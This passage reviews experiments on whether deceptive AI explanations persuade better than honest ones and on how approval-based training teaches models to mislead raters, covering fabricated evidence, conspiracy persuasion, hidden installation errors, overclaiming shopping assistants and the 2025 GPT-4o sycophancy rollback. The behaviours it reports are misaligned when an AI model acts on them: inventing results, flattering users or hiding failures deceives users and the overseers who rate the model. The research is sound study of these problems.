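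### Claims are cheaper without checking

Together, the two sets of experiments suggest that an explainer that doesn't have to check its claims can make more of them, though a false claim need not persuade better than a true one. They don't show whether inaccuracy causes any of the gain in persuasion or only accompanies it. A model pushed to produce many facts may run out of ones it can state reliably and start guessing, in which case a model with more reliable information could be just as persuasive without the errors. In the 2025 experiments, training some models to imitate successful conversations raised the share of accurate claims by 4.9 percentage points without making them less persuasive. In the 2026 experiments, some AI models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate.

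Some of the inaccurate claims may also have been honest mistakes. An honest model has to omit or hedge only the claims it doubts, so how much less persuasive it becomes depends on how many claims it doubts and whether it can replace them with true ones. A broad political issue may have hundreds of relevant facts, but the farmer's assistant has ten trials. Once it has described them, it can add to its case only by looking for more evidence or inventing some.

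Models also use persuasive techniques when nobody has asked them to persuade. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) simulated conversations in which users wanted information or advice, and used an AI model to label the persuasive techniques in the replies. Nearly every reply contained at least one, and 69% appealed to logic, compared with 23% of human replies to similar questions on Reddit. The labels covered even ordinary encouragement, and the study didn't measure whether the replies changed anyone's mind. But the results suggest that people who rate everyday answers see plenty of arguments.

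Those raters may not notice which claims are false. In the 2026 experiments, how strongly people felt that their partner had "lied or made things up" was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). They were also as likely to feel that they had learned a lot from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. If raters respond in the same way, a model gains as much approval by adding unchecked claims as by adding checked ones.

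## Do deceptive AI explanations persuade more in experiments?

Experiments seem to give conflicting results on whether deception helps an AI persuade people. One research team reported in 2022 that deceptive explanations were as convincing as honest ones, and in 2025 that they were more convincing. A second team found that an AI was as good at arguing people into conspiracy theories as out of them, but not when it had to stick to accurate claims. In a third team's experiments, AI models moved people toward both right and wrong answers, and which effect was larger depended on the measure.

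Most of these results come from comparing arguments for true conclusions with arguments for false ones. Only the conspiracy experiments also provide evidence about how allowing the explainer to lie affects persuasion when the conclusion stays the same. None of the three teams compared models trained with different rewards. They told the models what to argue for instead.

### News headlines

Danry and colleagues showed 589 people 20 news headlines each. Participants rated how true each headline seemed, saw an AI's verdict ("This is true" or "This is false"), and could then revise their rating. *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, reports that 289 participants saw only the verdict, while the other 300 also saw an explanation. About half of the explanations supported the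 wrong verdict.

GPT-3, a language model from 2020, wrote the explanations. The researchers gave it some examples drawn from journalists' fact-checks, followed by a headline and the words "This is TRUE because" or "This is FALSE because", and it completed the sentence. One false headline claimed that Planned Parenthood, an American provider of abortions and other health care, had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza". GPT-3's honest explanation was only that the organization hadn't said anything about such an event, while its deceptive one described a nationwide bus tour with stops in Raleigh and several other cities.

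Honest explanations changed ratings by 0.54 points on true headlines and 0.39 on false ones. Deceptive explanations changed them by 0.40 points more on true headlines and 0.29 more on false ones. The two kinds of explanation did not differ significantly in length, reading level or tone, so the amount of text probably wasn't the reason.

Much of the change came from the verdict, though. These are the average final ratings on the five-point scale, where a higher number means more belief in the headline, calculated from the paper's regression:

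| What people saw | False headlines | True headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdict | 1.68 | 3.62 |
| Correct verdict and honest explanation | 1.61 | 3.77 |
| Wrong verdict | 2.39 | 2.61 |
| Wrong verdict and deceptive explanation | 2.64 | 2.36 |

Adding a deceptive explanation to a wrong verdict moved ratings about 0.25 points further than the verdict alone, enough to make people rate false headlines as more likely to be true than true headlines. Adding an honest explanation to a correct verdict moved ratings only 0.07 points further for false headlines and 0.15 points further for true ones.

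Honest explanations may have added less because people already leaned toward the right answer. If nearly everyone who changed a rating moved toward the AI's verdict, ratings of false headlines must have started at about 2.0. An honest explanation could then lower the rating by at most 1 point, while a deceptive one could raise it by 3. Honest explanations did better relative to the room they had, moving ratings about 39% of the way they could, compared with about 23% for deceptive ones. But ratings of true headlines started at about 3.25, which left similar room in both directions, and there honest explanations moved ratings about 31% of the way and deceptive ones 42%. A lack of room could explain the result for false headlines, but probably not the one for true headlines.

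Danry and colleagues preregistered their experiment but not this comparison between honest and deceptive explanations, which is another reason for caution. They also measured persuasion as the size of the change in belief in either direction, so a person who distrusted an explanation and moved away from its verdict would count as persuaded.

The experiment also counted an explanation as "honest" if it supported the correct verdict, and some of these explanations contained mistakes. For example, GPT-3 supported a true headline about President Biden's falling approval ratings by describing a poll on the vice president. GPT-3 was completing a sentence that someone else had begun, so the experiment didn't test how well an explainer persuades when it believes its conclusion and picks the best true reasons for it.

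Invalid logic weakened some of the deceptive explanations. An explanation counted as logically invalid if its reasons could be true without making the verdict true. The bus tour explanation was invalid because a tour with a different name would not confirm the headline. For false headlines, ratings were 0.35 points lower when the deceptive explanation was invalid than when it was valid. Invalid logic made no significant difference to deceptive explanations that attacked true headlines. People may demand a better argument before accepting a strange claim than before doubting an ordinary one.

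People who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were no better at resisting deceptive explanations. People who thought they knew more about a false headline were slightly more likely to believe it after reading a deceptive explanation.

The effect of explanations also depended on the subject. Danry and colleagues repeated the experiment with 610 people, using trivia statements such as "The black box in a plane is black". The wrong verdict had a larger effect than it had on headlines, and adding a deceptive explanation did not increase that effect by a statistically significant amount. The researchers suggest that people care less about trivia and so need less convincing. If so, people rating AI answers on subjects they care little about may accept a wrong answer with or without a good explanation.

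### The earlier result

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2022), in *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are Just As Convincing As Honest*, had described a smaller version of the experiment, with 128 people and 14 headlines. It measured how accurately people told true headlines from false ones:

| Headlines | Before any explanation | After an honest explanation | After a deceptive explanation |
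|---|---|---|---|
| True | 53% | 84% | 42% |
| False | 63% | 79% | 26% |

Honest explanations raised accuracy by about 24 points on average, and deceptive ones lowered it by about the same amount. The researchers inferred that the two kinds of explanation were equally convincing because deceptive ones significantly reduced accuracy, but they did not report a test of whether the two effects were the same size.

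In the smaller experiment, explanations changed accuracy much more when they argued that a headline was true, whether or not it was. Such arguments changed accuracy by 31 points when they were honest and 37 when they were deceptive, while arguments that a headline was false changed it by only 17 and 11 points. In the larger experiment, the biggest changes came instead from arguments that true headlines were false. The two experiments therefore differ on which arguments persuade most, as well as on whether deception has an advantage. The larger one used only 28 headlines, and a different set might have given a different result.

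GPT-3 is also much less capable than current models. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 study by the AI company Anthropic as evidence that each generation of models is more persuasive than the last. But a better model could make both honest and deceptive explanations more persuasive, so we can infer little from this about the gap between them.

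### Conspiracy theories

*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* describes three experiments that avoid some of these problems. The 2,724 American participants each described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence that it was true. Each then exchanged up to ten messages with the AI model GPT-4o, which argued either for or against the theory. The researchers analysed only people whose initial confidence was between 25% and 75%, so that belief had room to rise or fall.

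The instructions in the first two experiments allowed the model to lie and invent evidence. The researchers removed GPT-4o's safeguards for the first experiment and used the standard version for the second. In the third, they told the standard version to be as persuasive as it could "without lying or inventing evidence".

| Version of GPT-4o | People | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory | Fall in belief when it argued against |
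|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards, free to lie | 1,092 | 13.7 points | 12.1 points |
| Standard, free to lie | 814 | 11.9 points | 12.9 points |
| Standard, told to use only accurate claims | 818 | 4.8 points | 11.2 points |

In the most striking case, a participant was 49% sure that the government was using aircraft trails to control people's behaviour. The AI described supposedly classified documents, along with laboratory tests that had found barium and aluminium in the air. By the end of the conversation, the participant was 99% sure.

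In the first two experiments, when the model was free to lie, there was no significant difference on average between how persuasive it was when arguing for a conspiracy theory and when arguing against it. OpenAI's safeguards made no detectable difference either, since the standard model argued for conspiracy theories just as readily.

Whether the AI persuaded more when arguing for or against a theory varied by subject. In the first experiment, it moved belief in theories about the 11 September attacks by 26 points when it argued against them and 19 when it argued for them. For theories about manipulated US elections, it moved belief by 6 points when it argued against them (not statistically significant) and 14 when it argued for them. Only about 50 people discussed each of these subjects, so the differences may be due to chance.

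### What the freedom to lie added

Comparing the second experiment with the third gives an estimate of how much the freedom to lie increased persuasion. When the AI argued for conspiracy theories, belief in them rose by 11.9 points if it was free to lie and 4.8 points if it was not, a difference of about 7 points. When it argued against them, the freedom to lie increased persuasion by 1.7 points, which was not statistically significant, and the published margins of error suggest the true increase could be anywhere from slightly below zero to nearly 5 points. Participants were not randomly assigned between the two experiments, so differences between the groups might also have affected these figures.

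Telling the model to use only accurate claims did make it more accurate. The researchers had another AI model score the accuracy of each claim, about 40 per conversation, from 0 to 100. When the standard model was free to lie, its claims averaged 77 if it argued for a theory and 89 if it argued against one. With the instruction, they averaged 90 and 91. The claims against the theories were already mostly accurate, so the instruction ruled out few of them.

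The model without safeguards made less accurate arguments against conspiracy theories than the standard model did, with an average accuracy score of 79, but its arguments were no more effective. This is further evidence that lying adds little to a good case. An AI arguing against a popular conspiracy theory usually has plenty of true evidence to use.

### Refusing to argue

The fall from 11.9 points to 4.8 occurred partly because the model made a weaker case, and partly because it didn't argue for the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to. The researchers read 60 of these conversations and found that the model often began by arguing for the theory, then turned against it as it set out accurate facts. These conversations lowered belief by 14.4 points on average.

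If 15% of conversations lowered belief by 14.4 points and the overall average was a rise of 4.8, the rest must have raised belief by about 8 points. That is consistent with an effect 67% as large as in the second experiment, although the paper describes it as 67% smaller. An effect 67% smaller would be a rise of only about 4 points, which is less than the overall average, even though that average includes the conversations that lowered belief. So of the 7 points lost, about 4 came from weaker arguments and 3 from the model failing to argue for the theory.

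The model may also have failed more often on the least plausible theories, making the remaining ones easier to defend. To allow for this, the researchers compared only theories the model was willing to argue for under the accuracy instruction. Truth still had an advantage of 3.2 points, though the range of uncertainty around that estimate nearly included zero.

An honest explainer should refuse to argue for a theory it doesn't believe, even if each of its claims would be accurate. The accuracy instruction still allowed paltering, or misleading people with true statements. Paltering had an effect of 8 points, about two thirds of the model's effect when it was free to lie. In the negotiation experiment by Rogers and colleagues, human palterers did nearly as well as liars.

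Another result makes it less clear that the false claims made the AI persuasive. In the first experiment, the quarter of pro-conspiracy conversations with the most accurate claims raised belief by 13.4 points, almost the same as the average for all such conversations. In the second experiment, the most accurate quarter raised belief by 9.7 points, compared with an average of 11.9. If false claims were essential to the AI's case, conversations with few of them should have been much less persuasive.

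One possible explanation is that accuracy depended on the theory. Some theories are closer to the truth than others, and a model that is free to lie can argue for those with fewer lies because real evidence is available. The most accurate conversations may therefore have been about the theories that were easiest to defend. The instruction may also have changed more than the accuracy of the claims, for example by making the model more cautious or more likely to mention evidence on the other side. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to vary the accuracy of the claims while keeping the theory and tone the same.

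### Large changes, approval and corrections

Arguments for the truth did produce more of the very large changes in belief, even when the model was free to lie. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against a theory moved at least 40 points in the intended direction, compared with 8% of those who heard the case for one. Arguments for a theory more often produced small changes. This suggests that the AI persuaded many people that a theory might have some truth to it, but fewer to abandon their doubts altogether. The researchers noticed this pattern after seeing the results. People's belief also started slightly above 50%, which left a little more room for large falls than for large rises.

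The AI was about equally persuasive arguing for and against conspiracy theories, but people rated it more highly when it argued for them. In the first experiment, they rated the quality of its arguments at 4.11 out of 5 when it argued for the conspiracy theory and 3.84 when it argued against it. They also found the pro-conspiracy AI more informative and more collaborative, and their trust in AI rose more after talking to it. The second experiment gave similar results. When an AI is trained on human approval, these ratings may matter more than how much it changed people's beliefs.

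The researchers suggest that people were responding to whether the AI supported their judgment, which has little to do with deception. People had chosen theories they found partly credible, so an AI that argued against the theory was challenging their judgment, and one that argued for it was supporting them. An honest AI could win the same approval by agreeing with people who were right, but it could not agree with people who were wrong. An AI trained on approval would have a reason to agree with both.

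A correction reversed the increase in belief. Everyone who had heard the AI's case for a conspiracy theory then learned that it might have misled them, and talked to a second AI that rebutted the first one's false claims. Their belief fell by 17.7 points in the first experiment and 14.6 points in the second, ending up lower than it had been at the start in both.

This is encouraging, but the correction was made under unusually good conditions. It came immediately, answered the particular claims each person had heard, and came with an admission from the people who had arranged the deception. The experiments don't show how much of the fall came from the admission and how much from the rebuttal.

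### A quiz with money at stake

Beliefs about conspiracy theories are hard to score, because some theories may be partly true. Liu and colleagues used a quiz of ten two-choice questions with definite right answers, and paid people for getting them right. Some people took the quiz alone, while others chatted about each question with a persuader, either another participant or the AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers randomly chose whether the persuader should push the right or wrong answer, and paid human persuaders when the quiz taker chose the assigned answer.

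The persuader argued for the wrong answer about half the time, so the side it took was no evidence of which answer was right. Quiz takers who knew nothing about the subject should have ignored its recommendation unless its arguments contained something they could check. The researchers did not tell quiz takers about this split but did warn them that the help "may or may not be helpful".

A second experiment used another AI model, DeepSeek v3, and a partly different set of questions. The last two columns of the table adjust for how many answers people already knew. They show the share of errors people would have made alone that disappeared when the persuader argued for the right answer, and the share of correct answers that was lost when it argued for the wrong one.

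| Persuader | Accuracy alone | Accuracy when pushed toward the right answer | Accuracy when pushed toward the wrong answer | Errors removed | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70% | 82% | 55% | 41% | 22% |
| Human | 70% | 78% | 62% | 26% | 11% |
| DeepSeek v3 | 75% | 84% | 58% | 34% | 23% |

Both AI models lowered accuracy when they argued for wrong answers by more percentage points than they raised it when they argued for right ones. Claude lowered it by 15.1 points and raised it by 12.2. But people who took the quiz alone got 70% right, so accuracy could rise by only 30 points and could fall by 70. As a share of the possible change, Claude's effect was about twice as large when it argued for the right answer. DeepSeek's effect was also larger for right answers, but by a somewhat smaller ratio.

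Even the comparison in percentage points is uncertain. Liu and colleagues also report that when Claude pushed the right answer, people chose it 88.6% of the time. With only two possible answers, this should equal accuracy in the same cases, but the reported accuracy is 82.4%, and it isn't clear why the figures differ. If 88.6% is correct, Claude raised accuracy by about 18 points, and truthful persuasion had the larger effect in percentage points as well.

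Part of this advantage probably came from what people already knew, since someone who knows the right answer is hard to talk out of it and those who chose the wrong one were often guessing. In the conspiracy experiments, people discussed subjects they were unsure about, and the truth advantage disappeared when the AI could lie. Both results would make sense if telling the truth helps an explainer mainly when listeners know enough to recognise it.

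Claude was more persuasive than the paid humans, by 3.5 percentage points when arguing for right answers and 10.3 when arguing for wrong ones. DeepSeek was significantly better than the humans only when arguing for wrong answers. But the humans already persuaded 85% of people to choose the right answer, which left the models little room to do better, so these results don't show that the models are better at lying than at telling the truth.

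Liu and colleagues also looked for features of the messages that might explain Claude's lead. Claude wrote about 70 words per question and the humans wrote 14, but when the researchers considered several features together, only Claude's greater use of words like "absolutely" and "completely" helped to explain the lead. Claude hedged less than the humans, but how often persuaders hedged did not predict how often they succeeded. The experiments on hedging give better evidence on that question because they varied the hedges deliberately, while here the persuaders chose their own words. DeepSeek used extreme words even more than Claude and was less persuasive, so confident wording can't be the whole explanation.

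### Repeated questions

The AI models became less persuasive as the quiz went on, while human persuaders did not. On the first question, people went along with Claude about 13 percentage points more often than with a human persuader. That lead shrank by about a point with each question, which would leave it at about 4 points by the tenth.

Claude lost influence mainly when it pushed wrong answers. Compliance with wrong answers fell by about 1.6 points per question, or roughly 14 points over the whole quiz, while compliance with right answers did not fall significantly. DeepSeek showed the same pattern.

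People seem to have noticed when the AI was wrong. Quiz takers followed Claude's recommendations 72.6% of the time before it pushed a wrong answer while they remained at least 80% confident in the right one, and 60.5% of the time afterward. There was no similar fall after people caught a human persuader. Liu and colleagues suggest that the AI models' repetitive style may also have made people more resistant, though that alone would not explain why right answers remained persuasive.

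This resembles the track record an honest explainer needs to regain trust, but here people could build one without being given the answers. They recognized some of the errors from their own knowledge and became more careful about the rest. An explainer that is wrong only about things its listeners don't know would not lose trust this way.

### Where the results still conflict

Separating the comparisons removes some of the disagreement. When GPT-4o was free to lie, it promoted conspiracy theories as effectively as it refuted them, but when it could use only accurate claims, refuting them worked better. These findings are compatible because GPT-4o was following different rules in each case. The headline experiments don't conflict with either finding, because they made only the truth comparison.

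The experiments had mixed results on whether truth has an advantage when the explainer is free to say anything. Falsehood was more persuasive in the larger headline experiment, truth and falsehood were about equally persuasive in the conspiracy experiments, and truth was more persuasive in the quiz after accounting for the room for improvement. Starting beliefs explain some of this, and listeners' knowledge may explain more. But the experiments also differed in their subjects, their models and the length of the exchange, so we can't tell which difference matters most.

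The results also differ on how much lying adds to an argument. In the political experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, telling a model to fabricate did not make it more persuasive, perhaps because the instruction barely changed the accuracy of its claims. In the conspiracy experiments, telling the model not to fabricate made its case for a theory much weaker. The results may also differ because most political positions have some good arguments behind them and many conspiracy theories have few, so a political persuader can do well without inventing any.

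If that is right, honesty should reduce persuasion most when little true evidence supports the explainer's conclusion, and least when the evidence is overwhelming, as it is against many conspiracy theories. The crop assistant is in between, because its conclusion is probably true but the evidence isn't strong enough to satisfy the farmer. None of these experiments asked an AI to argue for a conclusion like that twice, once with its real doubts and all the evidence, and once with permission to say whatever would persuade.

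## What happens when a model is rewarded for explanations that people approve?

Training on approval makes a model more likely to write whatever its judges approve. If honest explanations of correct answers get the most approval, and the model can produce them, it should become more honest and more accurate. If convincing explanations of wrong answers get nearly as much approval and are easier to produce, it should learn to write those instead. The outcome can depend on how much of the evidence the model is given.

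Suppose the crop assistant answers farmers' questions from long trial reports, and raters score its answers without reading the reports. When the assistant finds the answer in a report and explains it honestly, the raters approve 80% of the time. When it can't find the answer and says so, they approve 20% of the time. When it guesses and invents supporting results, they approve 60% of the time whether or not the guess is right, because they can't tell.

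The table shows average approval for three ways of behaving. In the middle column, the assistant has the full reports and can find the answers to 90% of questions. In the last column, its software cuts off each report after the first page, and it can find the answers to only 13% of questions.

| What the assistant does | Approval with whole reports | Approval with first pages only |
|---|---|---|
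| Always honest | 74% | 28% |
| Always guesses and invents results | 60% | 60% |
| Honest when it finds the answer, invents results when it doesn't | 78% | 63% |

Constant honesty earns more approval than constant invention with whole reports, but far less with first pages only, although the raters' tastes are the same. The mixed policy earns the most in both columns, so the incentive to invent results remains even with better access to the facts, though it applies to 10% of questions instead of 87%. Removing the incentive would require raters to catch the inventions. If they read the reports and approved invented results less than 20% of the time, admitting ignorance would earn more approval than inventing a result, and the honest assistant would earn the most in both columns.

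### How often the model already does it

Reinforcement learning works only on answers that the model sometimes writes, because the others are never scored. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses an idealised version of the process, in which training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(β*r*) and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The reward model's score for the answer is *r*, and β sets how strongly training favours high scores over staying close to the original model.

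Suppose the assistant invents results in 10% of its answers, and these score one point higher than its honest answers. Training multiplies the odds of an invented answer by e^β. At β = 1, the odds rise from 1:9 to 2.7:9, a probability of 23%. At β = 3, they rise to about 20:9, or 69%. If the assistant had initially invented results in only one answer in a thousand, training at β = 3 would raise that to just 2%. An honest answer that depends on a fact the assistant can hardly ever find would also stay rare after training, however much raters would like it.

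Shapira and colleagues show that the variation in scores within each group of answers can also matter a great deal. Under gentle training, the group with the higher average score becomes more common. Under strong training, the few highest-scoring answers matter most, so invented explanations could become the most common despite a lower average score if the best of them score extremely well. The same danger arises when developers leave the model unchanged and pick the highest-scoring of many replies, as Hackenburg and colleagues did in their political experiments.

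### A test with human evaluators

Wen and colleagues were the first to test systematically whether ordinary approval training makes a model better at misleading people. In one task, small language models answered two-choice questions about a story and argued for their choices. In the other, they wrote programs to solve problems. 35 experienced readers and 10 student programmers judged 250 questions per task, without knowing which answers came from a trained model. The readers had three minutes and could consult the story, which was typically about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) long. The programmers had ten minutes and could run the code. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

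For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on arguments about these stories and the other on general preferences between chatbot answers. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model for the programming task, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests. This imitated people in a pilot study, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

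| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Mistaken judgments, before and after training | Wrong answers accepted, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely changed. In the first setting, evaluators of the trained model made more mistakes than they would have by tossing a coin. A rough estimate suggests that nearly all of the extra approval went to wrong answers. If about half of the reading answers were right both before and after training, approval of right answers fell by around 10 points in the first setting and rose by about 2 in the second. A similar calculation for programming gives almost no change.

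Programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so the evaluators hadn't become careless.

The evaluators' comments help explain what went wrong. Both versions of the reading model made up evidence, but the original's was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, while the trained model's was more convincing. In one case, an evaluator agreed with the trained model's wrong answer because of economic statistics it had made up about free access to research journals. The trained model also picked out real passages that seemed to support a wrong answer, which could fool even people who checked them against the story. The original model's arguments sometimes began by supporting one answer and ended by supporting the other, whereas the trained model's supported the same answer throughout.

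The trained programming model wrote tangled code that evaluators found hard to read, so they relied on their own tests, which its faulty programs often passed. One of these programs passed every test an evaluator wrote but only 27% of the full set. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58%, and evaluators could easily find its error.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for correct answers and had people judge the answers to 160 of the questions. These models were right more often, but approval rose only slightly or fell. On the reading task, the reward didn't improve the models' arguments, and evaluators often answered that they weren't sure. A developer who compared the two kinds of training by approval alone would have chosen the one that produced more convincing errors.

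### The missing stories

Part of this result now looks like a product of how the researchers set up the training. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026), a post on the blog track of the machine-learning conference ICLR, re-examined the code. Chandna and colleagues had meant to build on the experiment, but noticed that their retrained reading models gave the same letter, either A or B, in about 98% of cases.

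They found that the training software cut off each story after about 480 tokens, roughly a tenth of a typical story. They had GPT-4o compare the shortened stories with the originals, and it judged that for 86% to 88% of the questions, the remaining text wasn't enough to settle the answer. The reward model never saw the story at all, only the question, the two answers and the reading model's argument. The reading model could therefore learn to sound right even though it could rarely learn to be right. This is close to the last column of the crop example, where the assistant seldom has the facts and its judge can't check them.

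Chandna and colleagues then repaired the general-preferences version of the reading task. They gave both models the whole story, switched from Llama 2 to the newer Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before it answered. With these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original setup.

To find out which change mattered, they ran the new version again with the shortened stories and the uninformed reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the missing text seems to explain why the original model learned so little. But accuracy did not fall as the reward rose, although it had when they reproduced the original experiment. Either the newer model or the reasoning must have stopped that decline, and they did not have the computing budget to find out which.

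The original team replied that they had withheld the story to imitate raters who don't have time to check a long text. They added that training software commonly shortens its inputs, and that companies without the computing power of the largest AI developers may still face this problem. The first part of the reply is partly reasonable, since many raters can't check what they read. But the evaluators in the experiment had the story and three minutes to consult it, and even limited access would let a rater catch some inventions that a reward model can't detect without the story. Chandna and colleagues also point out that the original paper mentioned neither limitation and presented its training as standard practice.

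Their evidence is limited too, because they repaired only one of the three settings and ran no study with people. The repaired model was still wrong 28% of the time, and nobody has tested whether those errors are more convincing than the ones it made before training. They didn't rerun the programming task, where the software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. That limit may have encouraged dense, unreadable code, but the problem affected far fewer questions than the missing stories did.

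The evaluators did accept more wrong answers from the trained models, so the experiment still shows that training against a judge that can't check the facts can produce explanations that mislead people who can check some of them. It is much weaker evidence of how often this happens when developers give the model and its judge the relevant text. Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but they doubt that this experiment shows how strongly models respond to it.

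### When raters see only part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) develops a general theory of raters with incomplete information. In its model, a rater sees part of what an AI did, forms a belief about the rest, and tends to prefer the behaviour with the higher expected value under that belief. Standard RLHF assumes the rater saw everything, so it trains the AI to maximise how good its behaviour looks.

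One of their examples is an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose a successful installation is worth 6 points to the user, a failure with a visible error is worth −4, and a failure with a hidden error is worth −6, because the user doesn't know to fix it. Installation succeeds half the time, and the log always records a success. If the log is empty, the user thinks there is a 20% chance that the assistant hid a failure and an 80% chance that it never tried, which would score 0. The user therefore estimates an average loss of only 1.2 points.

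An assistant that shows its errors is worth 1 point on average, and appears to the user to be worth that much. One that hides its errors is worth 0 but appears to be worth 2.4, so training on the user's ratings favours hiding. If the user were more suspicious, and put the chance of a hidden failure above two thirds, showing the errors would look better. In Lang and colleagues' simulations of a similar example, the assistant switched from one behaviour to the other exactly where such a calculation predicted.

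Lang and colleagues call one failure deceptive inflation. The rater overestimates how well the AI behaved by more than they would if it had behaved as well as possible, and the AI earns higher ratings as a result. They call the other failure overjustification, in which the AI gives up some real value to stop the rater from underestimating it. Suppose a program prints nothing when it installs successfully, and the user suspects that the assistant did nothing. The assistant may then learn to print long logs that the user would rather not read. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting describing last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

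Their main theorem is that if the behaviour that looks best to the rater differs from the behaviour that really is best, the best-looking behaviour must involve deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The difference between how good a behaviour looks and how good it is equals the rater's average overestimate minus the average underestimate. This difference is larger for the best-looking behaviour than for the best behaviour, which is possible only if overestimates are larger or underestimates are smaller.

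Rewarding a model for approval can distort its truthful explanations as well as its false ones. An assistant with well-supported advice for a farmer might accurately describe every field and measurement to win a suspicious rater's approval, even though the farmer needed only one number.

The theorem doesn't apply to raters who know exactly how the AI behaves and reason perfectly about it. Those raters would discount an empty log correctly, just as a farmer who knows how many assistants lie discounts "ten out of ten". The behaviour that looks best to them is therefore the best behaviour. Real raters are unlikely to know this much about a model in training, partly because training keeps changing how it behaves.

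### An assistant that learns to say yes

Raters can also lack information because they give their verdict too soon. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained an AI shopping assistant on the approval of another AI model that played the customer. The simulated customer compared two conversations and chose the better one before finding out whether the product met its needs. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang and colleagues checked the trained assistant's claims against its product records:

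| What the record showed | Assistant claimed the feature, before training | Assistant claimed the feature, after training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No entry | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Before training, the assistant claimed the feature 7.4 times as often for products that had it as for products that lacked it. After training, the ratio was only 1.4. A customer who knew these rates and initially thought a product equally likely to have or lack the feature should have been 88% sure it was there after hearing the original assistant claim it, but only 59% sure after hearing the trained one. According to Liang and colleagues, the model's internal probabilities changed less than its statements did, so training seems to have made it less committed to reporting the truth rather than more confused about it.

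They also tested how real people respond to approval-trained assistants. In the study reported in *RLHS*, 200 people shopped with one of two assistants. The researchers had trained one on immediate approval. They had trained the other on ratings from simulated customers who had already seen how their purchases turned out. The human shoppers rated the assistant before and after learning whether their product met the requirements:

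| | Trained on immediate approval | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit to the shopper | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Shoppers who regretted buying | 64% | 23% |

The benefit score is 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying an unsuitable product, and up to 1 for buying a suitable one, depending on the price. On average, shoppers with the first assistant would have done better to buy nothing.

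Yet the assistant trained on immediate approval, which misled people, got almost the same immediate ratings as the more truthful one. Perhaps the simulated customer liked good news more than real shoppers do, so the assistant learned to satisfy a preference that people hardly have. Or perhaps both assistants had learned a pleasant manner, and people were rating that. Either way, a developer who looked only at immediate ratings would have no reason to prefer the more truthful assistant, though it served people much better.

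The setting was also narrow. Shoppers chose from a few fixed questions and saw answers that the researchers had generated in advance. On a general test of invented facts, the approval-trained model scored almost the same as the model it started from (0.43 versus 0.44), so its overpromising may not have spread far beyond shopping.

### Approval for agreement

Raters who already have an opinion may approve of an answer because it agrees with them, as people seem to have done in the conspiracy experiments. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to endorse what a user believes even when the belief is false or unwise. An influential 2023 study by Sharma and colleagues linked it to approval. Wen and colleagues cite that study as evidence that people approve flawed answers that agree with them, and Shapira and colleagues cite it among work finding that some kinds of sycophancy grow stronger after RLHF.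 This may be because raters' choices teach the reward model that agreement is good. But Shapira and colleagues point out that most of this evidence was observational and couldn't separate the effects of a biased reward model from those of the training algorithm.

Shapira and colleagues give a testable condition for when training makes a model more sycophantic. Under gentle training, sycophancy increases if the reward model gives higher average scores to answers that endorse a user's false belief than to answers that correct it. In their experiments, such gaps were common and shifted the model's behaviour in every configuration tested. The effect also depends on how the model behaves before training. If it almost always corrects a false belief, whatever the user thinks, there are few agreeable answers for training to amplify.

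The best-known case in a real product is an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because it had made the model noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering users, the model endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's statement that month, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

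OpenAI first said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, 2025). Its fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, added to the many signals it already combined, including whether answers were correct and safe. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

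Approval also misled OpenAI when it decided whether to release the update. A small trial suggested that users liked the new model, and the company's standard tests generally looked good. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it went ahead because users had responded well. A trial that measures whether users like a model will tend to miss faults that the model learned from being rewarded for users' approval.

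OpenAI's account is weaker evidence about cause than an experiment would be. OpenAI called it an early assessment, the update changed several things at once, and the company didn't report what would have happened without the thumbs-up data. That data also came from users rating their own conversations. Paid raters who follow written guidelines have less reason to reward flattery, a difference Chandna and colleagues consider important.

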